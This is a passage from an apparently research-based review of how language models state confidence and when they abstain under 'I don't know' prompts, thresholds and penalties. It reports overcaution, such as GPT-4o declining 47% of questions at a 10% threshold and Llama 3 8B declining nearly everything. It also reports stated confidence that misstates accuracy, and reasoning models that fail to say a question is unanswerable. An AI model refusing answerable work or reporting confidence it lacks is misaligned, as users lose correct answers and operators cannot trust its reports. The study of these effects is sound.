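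A stated confidence of 95% is text the model writes, and it need not match the token probabilities. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's stated confidence on trivia questions was better calibrated than agreement among ten samples, with a calibration error of 0.07 against 0.14. Asking for two guesses with a probability for each reduced the error to 0.05, perhaps because considering an alternative lowers a model's confidence in its preferred answer, as it does for people.

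Xiong and colleagues found less encouraging results. The models they tested, up to GPT-4, mostly gave confidence values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but were right much less often than that. In one comparison, methods that used only the models' text had an AUROC of about 0.52 and methods with access to internal probabilities had about 0.61, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

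Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate how people talk about confidence. People like round numbers, and someone who writes "I'm 95% sure" on a web forum is describing their own knowledge. A model trained on such text learns when people use the phrase, which has little to do with whether the model's own answer is right. The clustering at round numbers fits this explanation, but none of these studies traced a stated number back to the training text, and assistant training may also contribute.

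The same clustering appears in newer open models. In Moon's final version of Tulu 3, 99% of stated confidences were at least 90%, so a 75% threshold would block almost none of its answers. Yet the models in that study got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when told always to answer.

Models are also more confident in an answer when the chat format presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an identically worded answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases from "very low" to "very high". The same bias applies when an operator asks a chatbot "are you sure?" in the same conversation, because the answer appears there as the chatbot's own.

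### How overconfident recent models are

ConfidenceBench tested the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than this baseline of random guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, at 0.367. Its stated confidence was almost always near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

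Not every model is overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four question categories. More reasoning seemed to help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high setting.

Models judge their own answers less accurately on harder tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on logical proofs. The other models had larger errors, and almost all were furthest off when they expressed high confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% on Humanity's Last Exam, with a calibration error of 0.50.

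In an experiment closer to office work, Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. When the folder held only the documents that contained the answer, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98%, but got 83% right. A 90% threshold would have withheld none of its wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, with an average of 94.5%, and got 95% of those right.

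In the other condition, the relevant documents were mixed in with many irrelevant ones. Based on the published counts, withholding every answer with a stated confidence below 90% would have stopped 14 of Claude Fable 5's 23 errors, but also 23 correct answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same rule would have stopped only 4 of 26 errors, along with one correct answer.

These counts are small, and Sánchez's own audit found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because they used a different date format or abbreviation. The true overconfidence is therefore probably lower. Across six models, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. A provisional regrading reduced that to about half, which is still too many for a company that plans to rely on stated confidence.

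### Where confidence fails worst

Stated confidence is especially unreliable for rare facts. Many of Moon's questions were about little-known people and works, and the models still mostly stated 90% or more. Agreement among samples works better, at least in principle. The model that gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would have scored one in three for agreement, so a 75% threshold would have blocked all three answers.

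Agreement among a model's repeated answers can't catch an error that the training text repeats, because the model makes the same mistake every time. Tian and colleagues found that the calibration error of agreement among GPT-4's samples rose from 0.08 on ordinary trivia to 0.45 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test for common misconceptions. The calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 0.02 to 0.35. This is consistent with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text in how often each answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the model could see the right answer among lettered options, but customers don't supply a list of options.

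A model can get a company's own rules wrong in the same way it repeats a common misconception. If most shops accept returns for 30 days and one accepts them for 14, a chatbot that hasn't been given that shop's policy may answer "30 days" all ten times it is sampled.

A model's judgment of its own answers should fail in the same way when its information is outdated, although these studies did not measure this separately. If a price appeared on thousands of pages before the model's training ended and changed afterwards, the old price will be the most probable answer. P(True) will also be high for that answer, because nothing the model learned in training reflects the change.

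A question may rest on a false premise, as when a customer asks about the cancellation fee on a plan the company has never sold. The model's confidence in its answer may then be high because the answer fits the question. The evidence for this is only indirect. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model with the same bias would tend to name a fee rather than point out that the plan doesn't exist.

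A model's confidence is easier to judge on questions that nobody could answer from memory. One ConfidenceBench question was about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On such questions, most models treated their answers as guesses and stated about 25% confidence, although the stronger ones were right more often than that. A test made up of these questions will therefore make a model's confidence look more useful than it would be when the model gives a plausible but wrong refund period.

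### Do models know more than they state?

Some researchers argue that models have usable knowledge of their own limits and mainly fail at expressing it. Kadavath and colleagues concluded this because answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kumaran and colleagues say that token probabilities and stated confidence capture only part of the information inside a model about whether its answer is right.

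In Moon's data, the final version of OLMo 3 stated at least 90% confidence for 93% of its answers, so the printed numbers hardly distinguished between them. But just before the model prints "95", it also gives some probability to "60", "80" and every other number. Averaging over all of these produced an AUROC of 0.79, and P(True) reached 0.81. Printing only the most probable number therefore discarded much of the model's information about whether its answers were right.

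For the final version of OLMo 2, the same averaging gave an AUROC of only 0.51, which is no better than chance, and P(True) gave 0.66. Learned self-knowledge also transfers poorly. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK) on trivia questions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. They also note that such a model may learn which questions are hard in general, rather than which ones it can answer itself. When they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, each was only slightly better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's.

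The evidence for hidden knowledge therefore supports ranking a model's answers by how likely they are to be right, but only weakly supports exact percentages. To get the ranking, an operator can use token probabilities, if its provider releases them, or pay for repeated samples. It can then recalibrate the scores on questions with known answers.

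## Does permission to say "I don't know" reduce false answers?

Models usually give fewer false answers when they are allowed to say "I don't know". They also give fewer correct answers, and this loss varies much more, from a few per cent of correct answers to nearly all of them, depending on the model, the questions and how the permission is worded.

### Selective abstention and a general drop in answering

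A chatbot can give fewer false answers just by answering fewer questions, as the chatbot in the worked example did when it declined 200 questions at random. Abstention is selective when the model mainly declines questions it would have got wrong. In a general drop in answering, the model loses right and wrong answers in about the same proportions as it normally gives them.

To tell the two apart, a researcher has to find out what the declined answers would have been. One way is to ask the same questions with and without the instruction and compare the totals. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, added a more direct check with a two-stage design. The model first answers or says "I don't know". After each "I don't know" it must also give its best guess, which software compares with the correct answer. The guesses give a measure of how selective the abstention was:

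J = share of would-be errors declined − share of would-be correct answers declined.

J is 1 if a model declines every question it would have answered wrongly and no others, and 0 if it declines at random. In the worked example, the instruction stopped 90 of 150 errors (60%) and 110 of 850 correct answers (13%), so J is 0.60 − 0.13 = 0.47.

### One line, three models

The simplest instruction in the study is "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know'", followed by a request for a best guess. The control prompt contains only a request for an answer. The full I-CALM prompt combines permission to say "I don't know" with a request for a confidence score, a points scheme (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, +0.4 for "I don't know") and five general principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

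Zong and colleagues ran these prompts on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The table shows their published rates as counts per 1,000 questions.

| Model and prompt | Correct | False | Declined | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, control | 453 | 517 | 30 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini, plain permission | 226 | 64 | 710 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini, full I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 0.44 |
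| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, control | 555 | 444 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain permission | 475 | 229 | 296 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, full I-CALM | 479 | 227 | 294 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, control | 305 | 658 | 37 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain permission | 2 | 0 | 998 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, full I-CALM | 217 | 230 | 553 | 0.49 |

The same instruction affected the three models differently. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave about half as many false answers and lost 80 of its 555 correct ones. GPT-5 mini gave 88% fewer false answers but lost half of its correct ones. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, stopped answering almost entirely.

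Llama's result also shows why the totals alone can mislead. It declined every question, yet it avoided 658 false answers and lost only 303 correct ones. When a model gets most questions wrong, declining all of them removes more errors than correct answers. A support chatbot that is right 85% of the time would lose between five and six correct answers for every error it avoided this way.

Zong and colleagues consider the plain line over-cautious and prefer the full prompt. Whether they are right for GPT-5 mini depends on L, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. Switching from the full prompt to the plain line removes 136 false answers and 138 correct ones per 1,000 questions, so the two prompts score about the same at L = 1. At L = 3, the plain line scores 34 points per 1,000 questions and the full prompt scores −236. A company that considers a wrong answer three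 times as bad as a correct one is good should therefore prefer the plain line, though a chatbot that answered no questions would score 0, only 34 points lower.

On harder questions, plain permission to say "I don't know" reduced correct answers almost as sharply as wrong ones in GPT-5 mini too. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the test on which Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models. With the control prompt, GPT-5 mini answered every question and got 87% wrong. With permission to decline, it answered only 16% of the questions and got 82% of those wrong. It declined 85% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 76% of those it would have got right.

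The best-guess method has two weaknesses. The plain prompt asks for the guess in the same reply, so the model can say "I don't know" and still give an answer. A chatbot that has to stop at "I don't know" might decline less often. The prompt can also change the quality of the guesses, which changes J. For Gemini, J rose from 0.31 with the plain line to 0.38 with the full prompt, but the correct and false answers a user would see hardly changed. The higher J mostly reflects worse guesses on the declined questions.

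### Which part of the prompt did the work

Zong and colleagues removed the parts of the full prompt one at a time, using GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| Prompt | Share answered | Share of answers that were false | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without the points scheme | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without the confidence score | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

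The points scheme and the principles made the model more cautious, while the request for a confidence score made it less so. Without that request, the model answered only a quarter of the questions, about as few as with the plain line. A model with no other way to express doubt may say "I don't know" even when its doubt is slight, whereas a score lets it answer and still signal uncertainty. The experiment didn't test this explanation. The score also helps a customer only if the chatbot or its software acts on it.

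Most of the points scheme's effect came from offering points for "I don't know". With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a false one, and nothing offered for declining, GPT-5 mini answered 85% of the questions, and 49% of its answers were false. Adding 0.4 points for declining lowered these figures to 69% and 42%. The size of the reward mattered much less. If declining earns r points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.8 moves that cut-off from 60% to 90%, but with the full prompt the share answered went from 59% to 61%. Raising the penalty for a false answer from 1 point to 100 also changed almost nothing. Even when "I don't know" earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, the model gave about two-thirds of the correct answers it was capable of giving, though it would have scored far more by declining every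 time. The mention of a reward seems to have worked as a hint that declining was welcome, and there is little sign that the model used the point values to calculate when to answer.

Of the five principles, "Do not make assumptions without evidence" had the largest effect by itself. Adding it to the points scheme and confidence score lowered the share of false answers from 42% to 37%, and adding all five lowered it to 36%. For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles improved results more than adding the reward for declining, so the most useful wording may differ between models.

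The full prompt had a higher J than simpler versions in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. It compared less favourably with software that kept only the answers with the highest stated confidence. Zong and colleagues report that when both methods answered the same share of questions, the full prompt's J was 28.7% higher on average. It was 78% higher for Llama and 16% higher for Gemini, but 8% lower for GPT-5 mini.

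### Questions that have no answer

Every question in the I-CALM experiments has a correct answer, but customers also ask questions that nobody could answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, alongside answerable ones. Some questions concern the future or events after the model's training, and others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or lack necessary information. One asks how much medicine to give a dog, and provides the dose in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

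The researchers count a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know", asks for clarification, corrects a false premise or adds a clear caveat. Another language model classified the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Without special instructions, GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the questions that called for it, and the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on 71%. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of these questions with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

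Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a system prompt of roughly 300 words. It tells the model "don't provide a guess and respond 'I don't know'" when there is too little evidence for an answer. The model is also told to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on false assumptions. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, though the researchers show the size of the increase only in charts. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall much.

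High precision on this benchmark is weak evidence that a company would lose few correct answers, because so many of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable. Suppose a model declines 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. If half of all questions are unanswerable, 89% of its abstentions are appropriate, which is its precision. If only 5% are unanswerable, precision falls to 30%, even though the model declines each type of question at the same rate.

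The benchmark's best-known result concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 78% to 81% in one pair and from 75% to 80% in the other, but abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 66% to 46% and from 71% to 43%, an average drop of 24 percentage points. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could recognise internally that a problem had no solution and still fail to say so. Both reasoning models Kirichenko and colleagues tested are early open ones, and the result may not hold for current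 models.

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) later tested part of the benchmark in *Dr. No* and reported the numbers that the charts leave out. They instructed Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, to refuse when the evidence was insufficient. On mathematical problems, the share of unanswerable questions it correctly refused rose from 71.0% to 82.4%, while the share of answerable questions it got right fell from 71.3% to 67.5%. The tradeoff was much worse on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine several facts from a text. Correct refusals rose from 83.3% to 90.9%, but correct answers fell from 48.3% to 36.0%.

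The same study contains a clear case of a model answering less often in general. On one test, the instruction raised the share of unanswerable questions that LLaVA 1.6, an older model that answers questions about images, correctly declined from 33% to 94%. But its correct answers on the answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. Another test pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable twin and gives credit only if the model answers the first and declines the second, so a model that declines everything scores zero. When the twin offered only answers that did not fit the question, the instruction raised LLaVA's score from 37% to 51%. When the twin's question did not fit the image, the score fell slightly, from 53% to 52%. The instruction's effect on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

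### Business-like documents and medical questions

The most encouraging results come from larger models reading documents. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) made about half of their questions about long documents unanswerable, for example by hiding a page or altering a table. A standard prompt allowed the models to abstain but didn't press them to, while a stronger version described consequences for incorrect responses.

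| Model and prompt | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 67.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5, standard | 62.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5, strong | 61.2% | 53.5% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strong wording prevented about 373 false answers to the 689 unanswerable questions. On the 837 answerable ones, the published rates imply about 42 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones. Across both sets, the model avoided about 18 errors for each correct answer lost, so it abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

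The ratio would be lower in customer service if fewer questions there were unanswerable. If 5% were, and the other rates stayed the same, the strong wording would prevent about 75 false answers per 1,000 questions and remove about 26 correct ones, or about three errors prevented for each correct answer lost. An operator could still reasonably accept that tradeoff. By the threshold formula, it is worthwhile whenever the harm from an error is more than about a third of the benefit from a correct answer.

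Even with the strong wording, GPT-5 still answered almost half of the unanswerable questions. A related test also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason step by step. It declined 86% of questions whose evidence had been removed, but only 38% of those where the document contradicted itself. A company with two conflicting refund policies online would face the second, harder case.

*CLEAR* (2026) tested abstention in medicine using answer options rather than a system prompt. It gave 17 models multiple-choice questions with the correct answer removed and let them choose a reply such as "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". When the option was "None of the above", asking for step-by-step reasoning made most models better at choosing it, and this improvement was larger than the one in ordinary accuracy. Asking an existing model to reason may therefore help it abstain, even though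 training a model to reason reduced abstention in AbstentionBench. Customers' questions don't come with a list of options, so the result is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would decline on its own.

### When a test counts every answer as false

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tests an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient, as part of a system that also includes an external check. Only ten of the 50 handwritten items in the main test should be answered. The other 40 lack the necessary information or contain contradictory sources.

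With the instruction alone, hallucinations fell from 19 to 0 for GPT-4o-mini, from 15 to 0 for GPT-4o and from 25 to 3 for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each declined one of the ten answerable items. These are good results, but a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would also have no hallucinations and would score 80% for accuracy. Ten answerable items are too few to measure how often the instruction makes a model decline questions it could answer, because one refusal in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between less than 1% and about 45%.

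A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, with the space for supporting evidence left empty. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, whether it was true or not, so all three models had a hallucination rate of 100% without the instruction. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. The test measures how well a model follows an instruction to abstain when it has no documents. It cannot show that the instruction prevented 100 false answers, because some of the answers given without it were probably correct.

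### Wording, competing instructions and pressure from users

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Madhusudhan and colleagues also tried a prompt that had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason about whether the evidence was available before answering. On science questions with images, this prompt did better than the strong wording, with the model answering 64% of answerable questions correctly instead of 60% and declining 63% of unanswerable ones instead of 42%. On documents, the model declined 83% of unanswerable questions instead of 71%, but its correct answers to answerable ones fell from 65% to 46%. An operator who tested the prompt on only one kind of question would have misjudged its effect on the other.

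The requested reply format may also affect how often a model declines to answer. GPT-5 mini declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions without being instructed to, both in the comparison by Kalai and colleagues and in OpenAI's earlier evaluation. With the I-CALM control prompt, which requires the reply to begin with "Answer:", it declined none in the revised version. Zong and colleagues also set the model's reasoning to its lowest level, so the format may not be the cause. Moon's experiments separate the reply format from the certainty level in the prompt.

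System prompts often contain instructions that conflict with abstention. The AbstentionBench prompt ends with "But first and foremost, you are a helpful assistant", yet it still increased abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues did not test the prompt without that sentence, so the sentence's effect is unknown. An instruction to be brief could do more harm, because many good abstentions consist of a caveat or a question back to the customer, which the model may drop to keep its reply short. None of the prompt comparisons above varied whether the model was told to be brief.

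Hintsanen's main test includes ten unanswerable questions worded to demand a confident answer. GPT-4o-mini answered half of them without the instruction and none with it, and GPT-4o also declined all ten with it. But Hintsanen, Zong and colleagues, and Kirichenko and colleagues all tested isolated questions. Their experiments do not show whether an instruction given at the start of a conversation still works after twenty messages, or after a customer has replied "just give me your best guess" three times.

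The I-CALM experiments suggest what customers might get if they press a chatbot for an answer after it says "I don't know". Under the plain instruction, the prompt required GPT-5 mini to follow "I don't know" with a best guess, and about 64% of those guesses were wrong. A company that wants its chatbot to withhold unreliable answers would therefore have to tell it not to guess on request, and test whether it complies.

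The strongest models in these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, date from 2025. If a newer model already declines most questions it can't answer, as Gemini 4 Carbon does on AA-Omniscience, the instruction would prevent fewer errors and could still make the model withhold correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 guesses more often, so the instruction may help it more. An operator can test whether the instruction helps by running a few hundred of its own customers' questions with and without it, then checking how many of the withheld answers were correct.

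## Do models apply the certainty level they are told to apply?

A stated confidence threshold is supposed to tell a chatbot how unsure it has to be before it declines to answer, which permission to say "I don't know" does not. Four studies from 2026 tested whether models follow such instructions by asking them the same questions under different thresholds or penalties. In two of the studies, models declined more often as the stated threshold or penalty rose, while in the other two they barely reacted. None of the four gives an operator good reason to expect that a model told to use a 75% threshold will actually apply one.

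### Four frontier models on factual questions

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran the strongest models in these tests: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions without a note, and then again with a note that set a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. The note told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, and said that abstaining would earn that percentage of the credit for a correct answer. For a threshold of zero, a separate note told the model never to abstain.

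| Model | Correct, no note | Wrong, no note | Declined, no note | Net score, no note | Net score, told 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

Net scores are per 100 questions. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

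Kalai and colleagues report that models abstained more as the threshold in the note rose, in all cases but one. Grok 4's net score rose by 20 points when the note set the threshold at 50%, so it must have given at least 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, unless it also gave more correct ones. Claude Opus 4.5 also responded to the opposite instruction. When told never to abstain, it raised its share of correct answers from 37% to 46%. If it then answered every question, about a quarter of the answers it had been withholding were right.

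Some of the gain at 50% may come from the mention of abstaining rather than from the number, since the plain question mentions neither. Comparing 50%, 75% and 90% shows the number's effect more clearly, because nothing else changes.

At 75% and 90%, however, all four models scored worse than a program that declined every question, which would score zero. A wrong answer at the 75% threshold loses three points, so a negative score means that the model gave fewer than three correct answers for each wrong one. Less than 75% of its answers were therefore right, although the note's instruction was to answer only above 75%. At 90%, less than 90% were right. Gemini 3 Pro's failure at 75% is the most surprising, because about 72% of the answers it gave without any note were right, and it needed to withhold only about five more wrong answers per 100 questions to reach zero.

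Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence. A model that assigns its answers a 95% chance of being right, when only 60% are, will fail this test even if it follows the note exactly. But a model with accurate confidence estimates will also fail if it ignores the note, and the scores don't distinguish between the two cases.

Another result suggests that the models did not make full use of an easily detected sign of doubt, disagreement between two of their own answers. Kalai and colleagues took two answers to each question, asked the same model whether they agreed, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if they did not. This consistency check lowered accuracy when the prompt stated no rule. With the 50% note in place, it raised GPT-5's net score from 18 to 30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 46 to 55, with smaller gains for the other two models. It also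 helped at 75% and 90%.

### GPT-4o when it is free to decline

To tell whether a model is overconfident or is failing to follow the threshold, researchers have to measure its confidence before giving it the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, did this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek (671 billion parameters), Qwen (80 billion) and Gemma 3 (27 billion). They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with one right option and three wrong ones, and in the first round they did not let the models decline to answer. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

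In the second round, the same questions came with a fifth option for declining to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o now got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%.

Wrong answers fell by 229 per 1,000 questions and correct answers by 337, so about one and a half correct answers were lost for each error avoided. Accuracy on answered questions rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Declining questions at random would have left it at 63.7%, so most of the drop in wrong answers came from answering fewer questions overall.

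The model could have done much better by using its token probabilities, for which Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90. If that figure held on these 1,000 questions, a program that also declined 566 questions, choosing those with the least probable answers, would have been right on at least 81% of the rest, however the errors were distributed.

GPT-4o did decline less often when its first-round confidence was higher. Ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points, and the model was as likely to decline as to answer at a confidence of about 77%. Kumaran and colleagues also tried to predict when the model would decline from the question's difficulty, its topic and how easily a search could find relevant material. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any of these, but it still explained only a modest part of the variation (a pseudo-R² of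 0.11, where 1 is a perfect prediction).

All four models also declined more often when their stated confidence was low, even after controlling for token probability. They were therefore acting partly on stated confidence, although it was a worse guide than token probability to whether an answer was right.

### Changing the confidence from inside

A model's confidence might predict when it abstains without causing it to abstain. To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering to change the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open-weight model.

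The researchers first picked 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. On 25, it had been far more confident in its answer than in the option to decline, and on the other 25 the gap was small. They subtracted the average internal activity of the second group from that of the first to get a direction that runs from low to high confidence. They then added or subtracted a small amount of this direction while the model worked on 500 other questions.

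Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. About 67% of the effect occurred through a shift of probability from the option to decline towards the real answers, and another 26% through a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

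This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention and resembles confidence, but it may not be purely confidence. The researchers built the direction from the gap between the best answer and the option to decline, so it may partly encode a tendency to decline regardless of confidence. Steering along it would then change abstention almost by definition. The small change in accuracy fits that reading. The steered model got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions, and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them. The difference would have been much larger if the signal had tracked correctness closely. Kumaran and colleagues also found no sign that the decision to abstain drew on knowledge of correctness beyond the two confidence measures.

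### GPT-4o with a number in the prompt

In the last round, the prompt included a threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The model was told to choose an answer, silently rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and give that answer only if the rating was above the threshold. Otherwise, the model was to choose option 5, to "seek the advice of an oracle LLM".

GPT-4o declined more as the threshold rose, and its remaining answers became more accurate. The threshold and the model's first-round confidence had about the same weight in its decisions. So the number did matter to GPT-4o, but it did not matter in the way the prompt described. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula to the decisions, from which one can work out the stated threshold at which GPT-4o is as likely to decline as to answer. Leaving out a minor term for the difficulty of the question, it is

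threshold ≈ 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in per cent. A model that followed the instruction would have a threshold equal to its confidence. For GPT-4o at 80% confidence, the formula gives 46%. The model was therefore already declining half the time when the prompt asked for much less certainty than it had.

Turned round, the same formula shows what an operator would get from a given number.

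| Threshold in the prompt | Confidence at which GPT-4o answers half the time |
|---|---|
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 75% | 96% |
| 90% | above 100% |

If an operator set the confidence threshold at 75%, GPT-4o would in effect apply a threshold of 96%. If the operator set it at 90%, the model would decline more than half the time even when its confidence was 100%.

The cut-off was also gradual. A model that applied the rule and was 80% confident would always answer at a threshold of 50% and always decline at 90%. By the fitted formula, GPT-4o at that confidence declines 53% of the time at the 50% threshold and 80% of the time at the 90% threshold.

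The excess caution is clearest at low thresholds. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model should never abstain at a threshold of 10%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at that level. The prompt's wording may be one reason, though the experiment did not test this. It described declining as asking an all-knowing adviser, which sounds better than giving no answer, and a model might reasonably choose it even when it was fairly likely to be right. A support prompt that offers to pass the customer to "a specialist" could have the same effect.

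In the formula, the number in front of confidence should be 1. Among the other models, it was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3. Kumaran and colleagues found that only DeepSeek gave confidence and threshold about equal weight. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters declined just 4% of the questions in the second round, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

Gemma 3 needed a different prompt before the threshold had much effect. With GPT-4o's prompt, it declined less than 5% of the questions at every threshold below 80%, and only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one with which it declined all of them. To a human reader, that paraphrase means the same as the original. The result shows that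 some wording can make Gemma respond to a threshold, but an operator can't know whether a particular wording will work without testing it.

### Penalties that models ignored

In RiskEval, a test by Wang and colleagues, the prompt gives the penalty for a wrong answer instead of a certainty level, so the model has to work out how sure it should be before answering. A correct answer earns 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the prompt. By the threshold formula, a model should answer at a penalty of 0.1 if it is more than 9% sure, and at a penalty of 100 only if it is more than 99% sure.

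The ten models range from the small Gemma 3n to Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). At each penalty, the sample was 128 questions for Humanity's Last Exam and 128 for GSM8K.

Abstention hardly changed, and stated confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty seems to have had no effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, where a model needs to be at least 91% sure to answer.

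| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its own confidence | Score | Score if software had applied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang and colleagues divided each score by the penalty plus one to make scores comparable across penalties. At these levels, the result is close to the negative of the share of all questions that the model got wrong.

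GPT-5-nano is the clearest case of a model failing to act on its stated confidence. In a test where the penalty for a wrong answer was at least ten times the reward for a right one, it put its chance of being right at about 50% on average, yet kept answering. Only 19% of its decisions matched what its stated confidence called for. Overconfidence can't explain this, because its reported confidence was low.

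The consistency column favours overconfident models. A model that always answered and always stated 100% confidence would have a perfect score. Qwen3-Next scores best of the five partly because its stated confidence averaged 94%, which is above the cut-off at the milder of these penalties.

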